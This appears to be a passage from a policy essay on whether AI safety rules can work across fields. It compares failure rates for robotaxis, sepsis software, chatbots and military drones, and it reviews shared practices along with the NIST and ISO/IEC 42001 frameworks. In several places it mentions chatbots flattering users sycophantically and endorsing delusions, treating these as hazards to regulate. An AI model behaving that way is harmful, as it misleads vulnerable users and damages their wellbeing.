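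The Pentagon reasonably argues that a supplier's contract is a poor place to settle how a country uses autonomous weapons. A government can avoid one company's limits by switching suppliers. But Anthropic's claim that Claude isn't reliable enough for a certain use is technical information that any buyer should want. Makers of medical devices routinely state what their products are not for, and hospitals don't consider this hostile.

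Common rules could require every maker of a general-purpose model to disclose which uses it had tested the model for and how the model performed. Governments would decide separately, through legislation and treaties, which uses to allow.

### No common unit for acceptable risk

A horizontal law might also set a single limit on acceptable risk, such as one serious failure per million uses. The table applies this limit to figures from the earlier examples, some of which are hypothetical.

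| Use | Failure | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Five-mile trip with a human driver | Crash with a serious injury or death | About 1 |
| Five-mile trip in a Waymo | Crash with a serious injury or death | About 0.06 |
| Hospital stay with Epic's first sepsis model | Missed sepsis | About 44,000 |
| Week of ChatGPT use, if it mishandles 1% of conversations with signs of suicidal planning | Mishandled conversation | About 15 |
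| Drone's search of a town for fighters | Civilian flagged as a target | About 100 million |

Waymo passes easily, and the drone fails by a wide margin, as it should. The other two results are misleading. Epic's model exceeds the limit by a factor of 44,000, but doctors would have caught some of the patients it missed, and the rest may have been no worse off than in a hospital without the software. Even a tool that saved many lives could fail this test. The chatbot's figure depends on what counts as one use. If the law counted messages instead of weeks, the rate would fall sharply without making anyone safer.

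A common unit of harm would solve part of the problem. Health economists measure illness and death in years of healthy life lost, which could cover road deaths, untreated sepsis and perhaps psychosis. But if a family lost its home after being wrongly refused a benefit, this measure would miss the harm unless someone's health also suffered. It also wouldn't account for whether a killing was lawful. A robotaxi company can reasonably point to crashes it has prevented when one of its cars kills someone, but an army can't justify deliberately attacking civilians by saving the same number of lives elsewhere.

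A law that covers every field can sensibly require the regulators in each one to choose a unit, a baseline and a limit, and to publish their reasons, but it can't choose the numbers for them.

### Five practices that rules could share

Different fields could still use the same methods even if they can't share a limit. The table tests five candidates.

| Practice | Where it transfers | Where it needs different content | Where it fails |
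|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | All four applications | Long conversations for chatbots; enemy interference for weapons | General-purpose models, before anyone has chosen a use |
| Safety case | Products with a stated use, such as a robotaxi or a sepsis score | The claims, and the baseline for judging them | Open-ended chatbots, if the case has to cover every use |
| Incident reporting | Robotaxis and medical devices | Random checks for benefits software; reports from clinicians for chatbots | Weapons, if armies keep mistaken strikes secret |
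| Control of software changes | All four applications | The tests, and how fast a release can safely go | Products built on a model that another company can change without notice |
| Named responsible party | All four applications | Compensation for a crash; possible criminal liability for a strike | Cases where that party can't detect or correct the fault |

Hazard analysis transfers well between products because it starts with questions that apply to any of them, such as who could get hurt and what might prevent it. Its rating scales transfer less well. Engineers rate how easily a driver could avoid a crash, but they have no good way to rate how easily a lonely user could resist a chatbot's flattery. The maker of a general-purpose model can still list dangerous behaviours, such as endorsing delusions, and leave each company that adapts the model to work out the consequences in its own product.

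A safety case for "a helpful chatbot" would be nearly meaningless. A narrower claim could work, such as that the chatbot avoids endorsing any delusion in 99% of 300-message test conversations. Narrow claims are also possible for weapons, such as a maximum rate of false alarms in a certain kind of terrain. But the evidence becomes outdated when the enemy changes tactics, and the reviewer usually works for the same government as the army.

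A common layer of rules could add the most in incident reporting. If the same fault in a general-purpose model affects a clinic's software and a companion app, the health regulator may see one strange case and the consumer regulator another, with no reason for either to connect them. Every report could name the underlying model and its version, so that a shared office could search for patterns across fields. This would require few resources, and no sector regulator can do it alone.

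Control of software changes is probably the easiest practice to share. Any developer can rerun its old tests before an update and release the update gradually. An army at war may not have time for this, but it can at least keep the previous version ready. The practice fails when a hospital has tested one version of a general-purpose model and the maker replaces it overnight, so the maker should have to give notice and keep the old version available for a while.

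Naming a responsible party gives victims someone to hold to account, but the right party is hard to identify when several companies have shaped one product. Wang and colleagues point to the US "component parts doctrine", under which the supplier of a part is generally liable only if the part was defective or the supplier played a substantial role in fitting it into the product. The doctrine works for a brake pad, which remains a distinct part of the car. But when a company retrains a general-purpose model for its own product, nobody can cleanly separate that company's work from the original developer's.

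The party held responsible for a fault also needs control over it. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, so holding it responsible for each military decision would make little sense. The Pentagon could test Claude but not retrain it. Rules could hold the maker responsible for known faults it didn't disclose, and the user responsible for choosing an unsuitable task.

### NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001

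The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one attempt at common guidance, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, in January 2023. It is voluntary and applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions: *govern* (assign responsibility), *map* (identify the setting and its risks), *measure* (test and track the risks) and *manage* (decide what to do about them). NIST deliberately doesn't say how much risk is acceptable.

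ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how a company manages AI. The company must have an AI policy, assess risks and impacts, audit itself and correct problems. Unlike NIST's framework, it allows an outside auditor to certify that a company complies.

Both documents avoid the problem of a single risk limit by letting each organisation set its own. That makes them usable in a hospital, a benefits office or a car company, but two companies can follow the same document and accept very different dangers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company works, not whether its product is safe. A chatbot company with excellent procedures could still release a sycophantic update if nobody had listed sycophancy as a risk.

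There seems to be no good evidence yet that either document reduces injuries, wrong decisions or delusions. The closest evidence comes from ISO 9001, an older standard for quality management. David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) compared California companies that had adopted it with similar companies that had not, nearly 1,000 in all. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. Companies that seek a certificate may be better run to begin with, and comparing them with similar companies can only partly correct for that.

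A regulator could test ISO/IEC 42001 directly by requiring clinical software vendors to get certified by randomly assigned dates over two years. It could then test products from early and late vendors on the same hidden set of patient records. If the early group's products made no fewer serious errors, hospitals would know not to rely on the certificate.
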